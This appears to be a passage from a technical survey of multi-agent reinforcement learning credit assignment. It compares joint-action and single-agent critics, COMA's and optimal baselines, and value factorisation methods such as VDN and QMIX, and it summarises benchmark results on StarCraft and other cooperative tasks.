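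FACMAC also replaces MADDPG's critic with a factored one, which combines a separate value for each agent into a team value. Peng and colleagues tested the new critic and the new gradient separately. On a StarCraft II map with two units and 64 enemies, the new gradient alone significantly improved MADDPG. On a harder map, MADDPG learned nothing useful with either gradient, while FACMAC learned to win consistently. For a simulated swimming robot, the new gradient made no difference with two agents, but it significantly helped the factored critic with ten. Larger teams thus seem to need both a critic they can learn and a gradient that evaluates it at up-to-date actions.

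### MADDPG today

Later work confirmed that MADDPG's critics work poorly for large teams. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), MADDPG solved a communication task with six landmarks and one listener but failed with five listeners. With ten, it did no better than agents that went to the middle of the landmarks. In a treasure-collecting task, Iqbal and Sha's critic, which learns how much weight to give each teammate, outperformed a MADDPG-style critic by 17% with four agents, 98% with eight and 208% with twelve.

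Lowe and colleagues suggested limiting each critic to nearby agents. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) tried this and found that agents learned faster and earned higher rewards than with MADDPG in cooperative navigation, but found little difference in competitive tasks. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) instead changed how MADDPG samples its replay buffer and had agents infer one another's actions. Both changes raised the highest rewards agents reached.

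According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, MADDPG is no longer widely used, but many methods have adopted its ideas. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names HASAC, MAT and SABLE as state-of-the-art methods that still use a centralised critic. HASAC also avoids relying on outdated teammate policies, because it updates its agents one after another with a critic that accounts for each agent's most recent policy. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (2026) uses two of MADDPG's test tasks, cooperative navigation and physical deception, but compares its method with HASAC and other recent algorithms instead of MADDPG.

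## Joint-action and single-agent critics compared

COMA and MADDPG made joint-action critics popular. Neither set of experiments showed that a critic needs every agent's action as input, because the joint-action critics also received information that the single-agent critics lacked, such as the global state in StarCraft. In 2021 Lyu and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic on more equal terms by giving neither the state. The single-agent critic used one agent's history and action, and the joint-action critic used those of the whole team.

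Papers after COMA and MADDPG credited joint-action critics with better cooperation, faster training and lower variance, usually without testing a single-agent version of the same method. Lyu and colleagues later proved two theorems that contradict much of this, at least for critics that have finished learning.

### The same average update

The two policy gradients for agent i differ only in the value they use:

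Joint-action critic: E( Q(h, u) ∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ | hᵢ) )

Single-agent critic: E( Qᵢ(hᵢ, uᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ | hᵢ) )

According to the first theorem, these are equal once both critics have converged. The proof first establishes what each critic converges to. A critic's update moves its estimate towards the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next step. If the same average update is applied to two different starting estimates, the rewards cancel in the difference between them, and the largest gap shrinks by at least a factor of γ. Repeating the update therefore leads to the same values from any starting point. The joint-action critic converges to the true expected returns, and the single-agent critic converges to the averages of those returns over everything the teammates might have seen and done.

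The rest of the proof uses the fact that ∇ log πᵢ depends only on agent i's own history and action. It is therefore constant across all situations in which agent i has the same history and chooses the same action, so the joint-action critic's average update over them is ∇ log πᵢ times the average joint value. The average joint value is the single-agent value, so both critics give the same average update in these situations, and therefore overall.

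The proof assumes that the policies stay fixed while the critics learn and that every combination of history and action keeps recurring. The 2021 version also assumes that histories have limited length and reach a stationary distribution. The 2024 extension by Lyu and colleagues replaces these last two assumptions with a discounted count of how often each history occurs.

An exact joint-action critic therefore can't improve cooperation by changing the average policy gradient. It also can't push the agents, which have to act separately, towards a plan that only a central controller could carry out.

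### A noisier update

The second theorem is that the joint-action critic's gradient has at least as much variance as the single-agent critic's. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The two gradients have the same average, so their variances can differ only in the average of the squares.

Consider again the situations in which agent i has the same history and action. The joint-action critic gives a range of values, while the single-agent critic gives their average every time. The average of several squared numbers is never less than the square of their average, a case of *Jensen's inequality*, and the gap between the two is the variance of the numbers. Leaving aside a constant for discounting, this gives

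Var(joint) − Var(single) = E( Var( Q(h, u) | hᵢ, uᵢ ) × |∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ | hᵢ)|² )

The right-hand side is the noise that teammates add to the joint value, weighted by how strongly agent i's policy responds to it. It is zero only if the teammates' histories and actions do not affect the return wherever agent i's policy can still change.

The 2021 proof mistakenly treats every entry in the outer product of a gradient vector with itself as non-negative, although the off-diagonal entries can be negative. The 2024 version uses only the diagonal entries, which are squares, and these are enough to prove the theorem.

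### The climbing game with exact critics

The earlier example of COMA's credit in the climbing game covered only one of agent 1's actions, left. This table gives the counterfactual advantages for all three when both agents play at random and the critic is exact:

| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays top | Agent 2 plays centre | Agent 2 plays bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +17.3 | −24.3 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
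| Middle | −23.7 | +12.7 | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Right | +6.3 | +11.7 | +3.3 | +7.1 |

The averages in the last column equal the advantages that a single-agent critic gives. The joint-action critic has learned that left and top is the best pair, but agent 1 receives positive credit on average only for choosing right.

Lyu and colleagues ran the game 50 times with each method. Both kinds of critic led the agents to right and bottom, which is worth 5, while a central controller always reached the outcome worth 11. The controller has a single policy over all nine joint actions, so it can make left and top more likely without making left and centre more likely. Separate policies can't do this at first, because when agent 1 plays left more often, all three outcomes in that column become more likely.

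Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners moved on from right and bottom to better outcomes. The actor-critic agents probably stayed at right and bottom because policy-gradient updates become very small once a policy has nearly settled on one action.

The game also shows how much noise each method adds. For random play and exact critics, the variance of agent 1's update, summed over the scores of its three actions, is as follows:

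| Signal used in the update | Variance |
|---|---|
| Raw return | 142 |
| Joint action value | 142 |
| Counterfactual advantage (COMA) | 125 |
| Single-agent action value | 16 |
| Single-agent value minus its average | 8.5 |

All five signals give the same average update. The first two are identical because the game has one step and fixed payoffs, so the joint value is the reward the team received. COMA's baseline removes only 12% of the variance. Most of the variance comes from whether the two actions fit together, and a baseline that doesn't depend on agent 1's action can't remove it.

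### Learning the value or updating the policy

If the single-agent critic's updates are so much steadier, why did joint-action critics gain a reputation for stability? Lyu and colleagues answer this with the *Morning Game*, in which two agents make breakfast. Agent 1 chooses the food and agent 2 the drink:

| | Agent 1: pickles | Agent 1: cereal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: vodka** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: milk** | 0 | 3 |

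A joint-action critic can learn this table from a few samples, because each combination always gives the same reward. A single-agent critic for agent 1 receives a reward of 3 for cereal on some mornings and 0 on others. If agent 2 chooses at random, the critic needs many mornings to learn that cereal is worth 1.5 on average and pickles 0.5. If agent 2 then starts choosing milk 90% of the time, cereal's value rises to 2.7 and the single-agent critic has to relearn it, while the joint table stays correct.

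When the critics train agent 1's policy, the joint-action critic gives the noisier updates. With the joint-action critic, the update for cereal uses a value of 3 or 0, depending on the drink. With a converged single-agent critic, it uses 1.5 every time. Lyu and colleagues ran 200 trials with each method and measured how much the policy gradient varied from one round to the next. The variance was zero with single-agent critics and above zero with joint-action critics.

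Both methods therefore have to average over agent 2's actions. A single-agent critic does this while learning the value, so its estimate may be out of date when agent 2's behaviour changes. With a joint-action critic, the averaging happens across the policy updates, so each update is noisier. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias in the critic and variance in the policy update, and they don't expect either method to be better in general.

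Teammates' observations, like their actions, add noise. In the *Guess Game*, each of two agents sees a random bit and has to guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both are right, 0 if one is and −10 if neither is. If both agents choose a safe third action, they get 5. A joint-action critic takes both bits as input, so it assigns a pair of guesses a value of 10, 0 or −10, with a variance of 50 when the agents guess at random. A single-agent critic assigns either guess a value of 0, because an agent cannot infer its partner's bit from its own.

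Agents with single-agent critics reliably learned to play safe, the best that separate policies can do, while agents with joint-action critics did so less consistently. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 made their training less stable. Larger batches of experience helped, as one would expect if noise was the problem.

### Results on larger tasks

Lyu and colleagues then compared trained critics on about a dozen tasks, usually with 20 runs per method:

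| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Similar performance | Meeting at a goal, merging traffic, predator-prey, pushing small boxes, three easy StarCraft II maps, catching a target on a small grid |
| Single-agent critic better or more reliable | Dec-Tiger, cleaning a maze, finding treasure, two navigation tasks, catching a target on a large grid |
| Both settled for a worse outcome | Moving a heavy box |

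In the box task, two agents must push together to move a box to a nearby destination worth 10 or a distant one worth 100. Under both methods, the agents chose the nearby one. As in the climbing game, an agent benefits from heading for the better outcome only if the other agent does the same.

*Dec-Tiger* produced one of the clearest differences. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure. If both listen, the team gets −2 and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The team gets 20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. Agents trained with the joint-action critic stopped listening and both immediately opened an agreed door, for an average reward of −15, while agents with single-agent critics did better.

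Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noise. Listening helps only if both agents then open the same door, and an agent can't rely on that while its partner's policy keeps changing. This explanation is plausible, but the 2021 experiments tested larger batches only in the Guess Game, so they don't show whether less noise would have restored listening in Dec-Tiger.

In the maze, agents earn a reward of 1 for each new square they clean, so they should take different paths. With a joint-action critic, both took the longer path. In the treasure task, one agent has to stand on a switch while the other walks through a door, and in some runs with the joint-action critic, the agents never learned to do this reliably. The same happened in some runs of the two navigation tasks, where agents mostly had to avoid collisions.

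Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of observations by enlarging the grid on which two agents try to catch a moving target at the same time. The critics performed about equally well on a 4 × 4 grid, but the joint-action critic fell behind on a 12 × 12 grid. A larger grid makes successful catches rarer and gives the joint-action critic many more combinations of histories to learn, although the 2021 paper claims that it only increases the noise from teammates' observations. The joint-action critic therefore scaled worse on this task, but the experiment doesn't show that noise in the policy update was the reason.

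The many ties are consistent with the first theorem but don't confirm it, because trained critics are never exact and two methods can also tie when a task is easy. Lyu and colleagues used easy StarCraft II maps because harder ones were too difficult for both methods in their basic form.

These ties contrast with the COMA experiments, where central critics beat independent ones on every map but also had the global state.

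### Critics that see the state

A critic that uses the state can also mislead agents that don't observe it. Lyu and colleagues analyzed this problem in Dec-Tiger in 2024. Suppose each agent listens twice and then opens the door that seems safer, choosing at random if it heard the tiger once on each side. The agents open different doors about a quarter of the time, and the average reward for opening the doors is −12.2. The two rounds of listening subtract another 4, so the team's expected return is −16.2.

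A critic conditioned only on the state receives the tiger's location but not how many times the agents have listened. Under these policies, the team listens on two of every three steps, so the critic values each round of listening as if another would follow with probability two thirds. This implies three rounds on average instead of the actual two, and the critic's value for listening is therefore −18.2, two points too low.

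The error is larger later on. Once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, their combined evidence makes them 99.9% sure of its position. If they listened once more and then opened the right-hand door, their expected return would be about 17.9. (The paper gives 19.93, which leaves out the cost of listening.) The state-based critic still gives −18.2, because the tiger hasn't moved. Lyu and colleagues prove that such errors don't always cancel when averaged into a policy gradient, so even a converged critic can push the agents' policies in the wrong direction.

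In practice, this bias often matters little. Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics on several StarCraft II maps, and state-based critics did best on most of them. Units in these battles see what is near them, and distant enemies rarely affect what they should do next, so the critic loses little by ignoring past observations. A state is also much shorter than a list of every agent's past observations, which makes its value easier to learn. In the box task, the state-based critic even led the agents to the destination worth 100, which Lyu and colleagues regard as bias that happened to help.

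For tasks where agents have to gather information, they recommend a critic that sees both the histories and the state. It gives the correct average gradient, but in theory it is the noisiest of the unbiased critics:

Var(histories and state) ≥ Var(joint histories) ≥ Var(one agent's history)

It still performed well in many of their experiments, including a predator-prey task with limited vision. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the critic being easier to train accurately. This changes the practical advice of the 2021 paper, which had concluded that steady policy updates mattered more than steady value estimates. When the critic is hard to learn, better estimates can be worth a noisier policy update. Lyu and colleagues recommend single-agent critics where central training is difficult or impossible.

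### How the noise grows with the team

Lyu and colleagues showed that a joint-action critic adds noise, but not how much. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, put an upper limit on it, assuming exact critics and agents that see the whole state:

Var(joint) − Var(single) ≤ (n − 1) ε² B² / (1 − γ²)

Here n is the number of agents, ε is the size of the largest possible counterfactual advantage of any agent, and B is the largest possible length of ∇ log πᵢ. The limit grows in proportion to the number of teammates and to ε².

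The proof splits the joint action's advantage into one part per agent. The agents can be taken in any order, and each part is the change in expected return from fixing that agent's action, given the actions already fixed. In the climbing game with random play, the expected reward is −3.4. It falls by 2.9 to −6.3 when agent 1 plays left, then rises by 17.3 to 11 when agent 2 plays top. The two changes sum to 14.4, the joint action's advantage. Because the agents choose independently, the variances of these changes also sum, so each extra teammate can add noise.

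In the resource-collecting example, each teammate adds 0.25 to the variance of the joint value, so nine teammates add 2.25 and 99 add almost 25. COMA's baseline removes all of this, as a difference reward does. Kuba and colleagues prove a limit for COMA that doesn't contain the number of agents:

Var(COMA) − Var(single) ≤ εᵢ² B² / (1 − γ²)

where εᵢ is the size of the largest counterfactual advantage that agent i itself can have.

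COMA's update can still be noisier than one from a single-agent critic. Both formulas are upper limits and can be far above the actual noise. In the climbing game with random play, both give a limit of 395 on the excess, but the actual excess is 126 for the joint-action critic and 109 for COMA. The baseline therefore makes little difference with two agents whose actions have to match. The comparison also favours COMA, because COMA uses a baseline and the single-agent method in the theorem doesn't.

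The second limit does not always stay constant as the team grows either. Kuba and colleagues point out that εᵢ can be very large if one agent's action can undo its teammates' mistakes. If the value at stake increases with team size, so does εᵢ.

### A baseline with less noise than COMA's

COMA's baseline averages an agent's possible actions by how often the agent chooses them. This seems natural, but it doesn't minimise the noise. A baseline never changes the average update, so the best one minimises the average squared size of the update. For a given set of teammates' actions, that quantity is

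Σ πᵢ(a) |∇ log πᵢ(a)|² ( Q(a) − b )²

where Q(a) is the joint value if agent i takes action a, and b is the baseline. The b that minimises a weighted sum of squares is the weighted average, which gives the *optimal baseline*:

b = Σ w(a) Q(a) / Σ w(a), with w(a) = πᵢ(a) |∇ log πᵢ(a)|²

Rare actions cause larger changes to the policy when they occur, so they need more weight than their probability alone would give them.

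Computing the full gradient for every action of a large network would be slow. Kuba and colleagues therefore measure the gradient only with respect to the action scores that the network outputs. For the usual kind of policy, which converts scores into probabilities, the weights become

w(a) = πᵢ(a) ( 1 + Σ πᵢ(k)² − 2 πᵢ(a) )

with the sum running over all of agent i's actions k. This needs only the probabilities and the critic's values, both of which COMA already has.

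Kuba and colleagues give an example with three actions, one of which is rare but very valuable:

| Action | Probability | Joint value | Weight in the optimal baseline | COMA's credit | Credit with the optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.14 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.43 | +88.3 | +56.3 |

COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal baseline is 43.7. The variance of the update is 1,321 with no baseline, 1,015 with COMA's and 673 with the optimal one. The COMA figure contains an arithmetic error and should be about 1,020. With COMA's baseline, the agent makes small corrections most of the time and a very large one when it tries the third action. The optimal baseline spreads the same average change more evenly.

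With only two actions, the optimal baseline removes all the noise caused by the agent's own choice of action. In the earlier example where agent 2 fires 40% of the time, firing earns 10 and not firing earns 0. COMA's baseline of 4 raises the score for firing by 3.6 when the agent fires and by 1.6 when it doesn't. The optimal baseline weights each action's value by the probability of the other action, giving 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The score then rises by 2.4 either way, which is also the average change under COMA.

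The optimal baseline can't remove the noise from teammates' actions. In the climbing game with random play, all three actions have the same weight, so the optimal baseline is identical to COMA's and the variance stays at 125. No baseline of this kind can do better, although a single-agent critic reduces the variance to 16.

### Training with the optimal baseline

Kuba and colleagues tested the baseline with five random seeds per task. On three easy StarCraft II maps, it made COMA's training steadier and increased its rewards. They also added it to a multi-agent version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change a policy. On one hard map, the win rate rose from zero to 90%.

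That comparison probably overstates the benefit for PPO as people normally run it. The optimal baseline requires action values, so Kuba and colleagues trained both versions with an action-value critic instead of estimating advantages from state values, as PPO usually does. The new baseline greatly helped this version of PPO on that map, but the result doesn't show that it would beat the usual method.

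They also measured how much the gradient's size varied during training. The optimal baseline reduced this variation by 40% in a StarCraft II battle with 27 agents. On four tasks where several agents control parts of one simulated robot, the reduction was 3% to 9%, with the smallest within the margin of error. The baseline still improved performance on most of the robot tasks, with the largest gain on a robot controlled by six agents.

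### Which comparison lowers the variance

Lowe and colleagues expected MADDPG's joint-action critics to reduce the variance of policy gradients, while Lyu and colleagues proved that such critics either increase it or leave it unchanged. These claims are compatible because Lowe and colleagues' Proposition 1 is about gradients from raw returns, whereas Lyu and colleagues compared joint-action critics with converged single-agent critics.

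A raw return contains the effects of everything that happens after the current step, including chance events and all the agents' later actions. An exact joint value averages over these, so its gradient varies no more than one from raw returns. A single-agent value also averages over what the teammates have seen and are doing now, which reduces the variance further:

Var(raw return) ≥ Var(joint action value) ≥ Var(single-agent action value)

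Applying the second theorem's argument twice gives the order. Replacing raw returns with a joint-action critic can remove most of the noise in a long task with a lot of randomness, but it removes none in the climbing game because the game ends after one step.

The theorem covers updates that multiply a value by ∇ log π, such as COMA's. MADDPG instead follows the slope of the critic, which can also vary with teammates' actions. In the earlier example, agent 1's slope is 10u₂, and a critic that averaged over u₂ would give a slope that does not change with u₂.

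"Variance" can also refer to the noise in the data that a critic learns from. Joint-action critics have an advantage here, as the Morning Game shows, but that alone is not evidence that they also make policy learning steadier. They may do so early in training, because a poorly trained single-agent critic can mislead the policy more than noise would. How long that lasts can't be determined from the theorems, which apply only once the critics have converged.

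### Local advantages

COMA gives an agent different credit for the same action depending on what its teammates happened to do, although the agent couldn't have known this when it chose. Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021), in *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called ROLA (robust local advantage) that avoids this. Each agent has its own critic, and its credit is

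Aᵢ(hᵢ, uᵢ) = Qᵢ(hᵢ, uᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) Qᵢ(hᵢ, a)

This is COMA's formula with single-agent values in place of joint ones. IAC-Q, one of the methods that COMA outperformed in StarCraft, uses the same formula but trains each agent's critic only on that agent's own experience. ROLA also trains a joint-action critic and uses it to reduce the effect of teammates' changing policies on the individual critics. This is meant to combine the joint-action critic's more stable learning with the single-agent critic's steadier policy updates.

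With exact critics, ROLA's credit for left in the climbing game is −2.9 whatever agent 2 does, and the variance of agent 1's update is 8.5, compared with 125 under COMA. The policy gradient loses no useful information, because agent 1 has to choose before it knows what agent 2 will do. Agent 1 still learns to avoid left, but more steadily. To reach the payoff of 11, the agents would have to use the joint values differently, for example to guide exploration, as Claus and Boutilier did.

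## Benchmark results: factored values, independent learners and shared advantages

The theorems about joint-action critics apply only to converged critics, so they don't show which method trains the best team in practice. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of StarCraft II battles that became the field's usual test. Its setup is similar to that of COMA's original tests. On these battles, QMIX, a form of Q-learning, performed better than COMA and learned faster.

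This result isn't evidence against joint action values in general, because QMIX learns them too. Unlike COMA, whose critic can take any form, QMIX restricts the joint value to a form that separate agents can act on directly.

### Splitting the team's value into parts

Agents with private observations can't look up the best joint action in a shared table. VDN (value decomposition networks, 2017) avoids the problem by assuming that the joint value is a sum:

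Q(s, u) = Q₁(h₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, uₙ)

Each Qᵢ is a network that takes only agent i's history and action. The sum is highest when every term is highest, so each agent can pick its own best action without knowing what the others see. Amato gives the general condition, known as *individual-global-max* or greedy consistency:

argmax Q(s, u) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, uₙ) )

The same condition reduces the computation needed for training. Q-learning uses the value of the best next joint action, which the algorithm can now find by checking each agent's actions separately.

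Despite the notation, these Qᵢ are not single-agent action values. Adding 5 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 5 from all of another's leaves the sum unchanged, so a single Qᵢ doesn't predict a return.

QMIX replaces the sum with a *mixing network*, f, that can be any function in which a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value:

Q(s, u) = f( Q₁(h₁, u₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, uₙ) ), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

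The agents' separate best choices then still form a best joint action. According to *Weighted QMIX* (2020), a follow-up paper, networks called hypernetworks take the state as input and generate the mixing network's weights, which are never negative. *QMIX* (2018), which introduced the method, explains that passing the state through the mixing network itself would be too strict, because the team's value would then have to rise with every number in the state. After training, each agent needs only its own Qᵢ.

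### How credit passes through the mixing weights

Both methods draw past steps from a replay buffer and reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, u))², where y is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. The correction to agent i's value is proportional to

( y − Q(s, u) ) × ∂Q(s, u)/∂Qᵢ

In QMIX, the second factor, the slope, can differ between agents and between states. If the team's value is 2 too low, a unit in the middle of the fighting with a slope of 1.5 gets a learning signal of 3, while a distant unit with a slope of 0.1 gets 0.2.

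In VDN the slope is always 1, so every agent gets the same update. VDN can still divide credit correctly, because the updates stop once the sum matches the reward. In the earlier example, the team earns 10 if agent 2 fires and 0 otherwise. At first, VDN raises the values of both agents' actions whenever agent 2 fires. But the sum can match the reward in every trial only if firing is worth 10 more than not firing and all of agent 1's actions are worth the same. Once VDN has learned these values, the error is zero whatever agent 2 does.

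### Why the climbing game doesn't fit

VDN succeeds in that example because the reward is a sum of separate effects. In the climbing game, however, the value of agent 2's action depends on agent 1's. When agent 1 plays left, the reward is 11 if agent 2 plays top and −30 if it plays centre, but when agent 1 plays middle, top gives −30 and centre gives 7.

A monotone mix allows only one ranking of agent 2's actions in a given state. If Q₂(top) is at least as high as Q₂(centre), the team's value for top must be at least as high as its value for centre in every column, which is wrong for the middle column. The opposite ranking is wrong for the left column, so QMIX can't represent the game, whatever weights it learns.

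If both agents play at random, the sum of individual values that best fits the payoffs gives each cell its column average plus its row average minus the overall average. VDN would then assign −9.2 to left and top, where the payoff is 11, and 8.8 to right and bottom, where the payoff is 5. Its agents would choose right and bottom, as independent learners do at first.

Greedy consistency doesn't require this mistake. The game has a single best cell, so agent 1 could rank left highest and agent 2 could do the same for top. A monotone mix guarantees consistency, but *QMIX* points out that other functions can be consistent. QTRAN, a later method, learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a VDN-style sum and can in principle represent many more games, but Rashid and colleagues found that it performed poorly on SMAC because its training objective is hard to optimise.

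### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They tuned each algorithm's settings on one task per environment and reused them for that environment's other tasks. Methods that learn only from their current policy's experience trained for ten times as many steps as methods with a replay buffer, for example 40 million against 4 million in StarCraft. Each final score is the highest average return that five runs reached during training.

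Besides StarCraft, the environments included *Level-Based Foraging*, where agents must often join forces to pick up food and the maximum score is 1, and a warehouse where robots earn 1 for each shelf they deliver. The speaker-listener task is the cooperative communication task from the MADDPG experiments. This table averages the scores over the tasks in each environment:

| Method | What the learned value takes as input | StarCraft | Foraging | Warehouse | Speaker-listener |
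|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | One agent's history and action | 16.7 | 0.67 | 0.4 | −18.4 |
| VDN | Joint action, as a sum | 18.1 | 0.65 | 0.4 | −16.0 |
| QMIX | Joint action, as a monotone mix | 17.9 | 0.60 | 0.2 | −11.6 |
| MADDPG | Joint action | 8.2 | 0.31 | 0.4 | −13.6 |
| COMA | Joint action | 9.6 | 0.27 | 0.6 | −30.4 |
| IA2C | One agent's history | 14.5 | 0.96 | 13.7 | −12.6 |
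| MAA2C | Global state | 13.2 | 0.97 | 17.1 | −10.7 |
| IPPO | One agent's history | 16.5 | 0.84 | 23.9 | −13.1 |
| MAPPO | Global state | 18.7 | 0.86 | 32.5 | −10.7 |

COMA and MADDPG, the two methods with joint-action critics, came last in StarCraft and foraging, behind even independent Q-learning. VDN and QMIX did slightly better than independent Q-learning in StarCraft and slightly worse in foraging.

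MAA2C is the most informative comparison for COMA. It is a version of central-V, which gives every agent the same advantage. Central-V lost to COMA on all four of the original StarCraft maps, but in this benchmark MAA2C beat COMA on every task except the matrix games.

None of the nine methods solved the matrix games reliably. Over 25 rounds of the climbing game, the best possible score is 275, and no method averaged more than 195. In the penalty game, when agents shared one network and the penalty was 25 or more, all nine methods converged to the safe reward of 2 per round.

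### Independent PPO and MAPPO

The last two methods in the table come from papers that further weakened the case for joint-action critics. De Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO (IPPO) on SMAC in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). Yu and colleagues followed with MAPPO in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022). Both methods became standard baselines.

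PPO compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data. Writing ρ for this ratio and A for the advantage, it maximises

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where *clip* keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6. This limit lets PPO make several passes over the same batch of games, while IA2C and MAA2C make only one.

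The advantage combines the rewards that followed the action with a critic's estimates of the state value:

A = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, with δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

MAPPO estimates the value function V from the global state and gives every agent the same advantage A, whereas in IPPO each agent estimates V from its own history. Neither method compares an agent's action with alternatives, yet MAPPO had the highest average in the StarCraft and warehouse environments.

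*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 methods on harder tasks without enemies. MAA2C and MAPPO were again among the most consistent methods, and COMA was among the weakest. QMIX did badly with larger teams. When seven agents foraged on a 30 × 30 grid, MAA2C scored 0.71 and MAPPO 0.57, against 0.06 for QMIX and 0.02 for COMA. But COMA beat QMIX on cooperative navigation with four, five and eight agents. These runs used default settings, so careful tuning might raise the scores.

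### Why COMA scored so badly

Rashid and colleagues criticise COMA for learning only from current data, which means it requires many games. This can't explain COMA's scores in the table, because MAA2C and MAPPO have the same restriction and all three methods received ten times as much data as QMIX.

Tuning probably explains part of the gap. COMA was competitive on only one of the five StarCraft maps, the one on which Papoudakis and colleagues had tuned the algorithms. Giving each agent its own network also raised COMA's scores on the two smallest foraging tasks, from 0.61 to 0.95 and from 0.45 to 0.92. But COMA also failed on tasks it had been tuned for. In the warehouse task used for tuning, its robots delivered 1.2 shelves per episode, compared with 49.4 for MAPPO.

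Robots in the warehouse get no reward until they complete a delivery, so exploration matters a great deal. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that networks with joint observations and actions as input need more frequent rewards to learn from. But independent Q-learning, whose networks have no joint inputs, also failed. In the table, the five methods that learn action values all scored close to zero, unlike the four that learn state values. Better exploration may help the methods that learn action values. In a hard warehouse task with four robots, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a score of 27.4 for CDS, a value-based method that encourages agents to behave differently from one another, compared with 17.1 for MAPPO and 0.02 for COMA.

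Some benchmarks also need little coordination. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) found that independent Q-learning did well in a two-player version of Space Invaders, where the players can't block each other and each can shoot as many aliens as possible. Replacing individual rewards with a team reward didn't hurt its performance. Tasks like this can hide the benefits of better credit assignment, but they don't explain why COMA did worse than independent learners.

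Errors in the critic are the most convincing explanation. COMA calculates its advantage entirely from the critic's predictions, so rewards affect it only through the critic's training. If a battle is worth about 100 and one unit's choice changes that by 1, a critic whose errors vary by 2 from action to action will give mostly meaningless credit, even though its predictions are 98% accurate. MAPPO's advantage includes the rewards themselves. Papoudakis and colleagues report that COMA's advantages had very high variance.

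Two later studies tested COMA's advantage inside PPO, which removes many other differences between the methods. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) changed little except how the algorithm calculated advantages. In battles of five marines against six, the MAPPO version won 75.2% and the COMA version won 0.9%.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, examined the credit each agent received in a team of three marines, one of which had a 5% chance of stopping. COMA gave that agent less credit than its teammates when it stopped, while MAPPO by design gave all three the same. Yet COMA won fewer battles than MAPPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that estimates need to be accurate as well as separate for each agent, and they blame COMA's reliance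 on one-step estimates. This criticism applies more to how COMA calculates the advantage than to how the original version trained its critic, since Foerster and colleagues used multi-step returns for that training.

### Averaging over one agent, several or all

Recent methods have tried to give each agent its own advantage without COMA's weaknesses. Zhao and Xie start from the observation that COMA and MAPPO subtract different averages of the same joint value. COMA averages over one agent's actions, and MAPPO averages over everyone's. Their method, MACA (multi-level advantage credit assignment), adds an average over a group of agents whose behaviour seems closely linked, and combines the three:

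bᵢ = ψ₁ b(all agents) + ψ₂ b(agent i) + ψ₃ b(agent i's group)

Suppose three robots must lift together to move a fridge, which earns a reward of 12. Each lifts independently half the time, and a fourth robot is idle. When all three lift, COMA's baseline for each is 6, so each gets a credit of 6. Averaging over the actions of all three lifters instead gives a baseline of 12 × 0.125 = 1.5 and a credit of 10.5. MAPPO would also give the idle robot a credit of 10.5, but a group baseline gives it zero if its group contains only itself.

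MACA forms the groups with an attention network, which learns how relevant each agent's observations are to another's. Agent i's group contains every agent whose attention weight passes a threshold. The weights ψ depend on the state and always sum to one. An evolutionary search adjusts them according to how much the team's reward improves after each policy update.

None of the three averages depends on the action that agent i took, so with an exact critic MACA has the same average update as COMA and MAPPO. MACA's benefit must come from less noise or less sensitivity to the critic's errors. The critic is also too simple to represent the fridge example, in which the fridge moves only when three robots lift at once. Its last layer is linear in the agents' actions, so like VDN it adds up their separate effects.

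MACA still performed very well. Zhao and Xie ran five seeds per task on SMAC and on SMACv2, a newer version with more randomness. These are some of the average win rates, in per cent:

| Task | MACA | MAPPO | IPPO | PPO with a QMIX-style critic | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 24.5 | 0.9 |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units a side | 79.0 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 61.1 | 2.0 |
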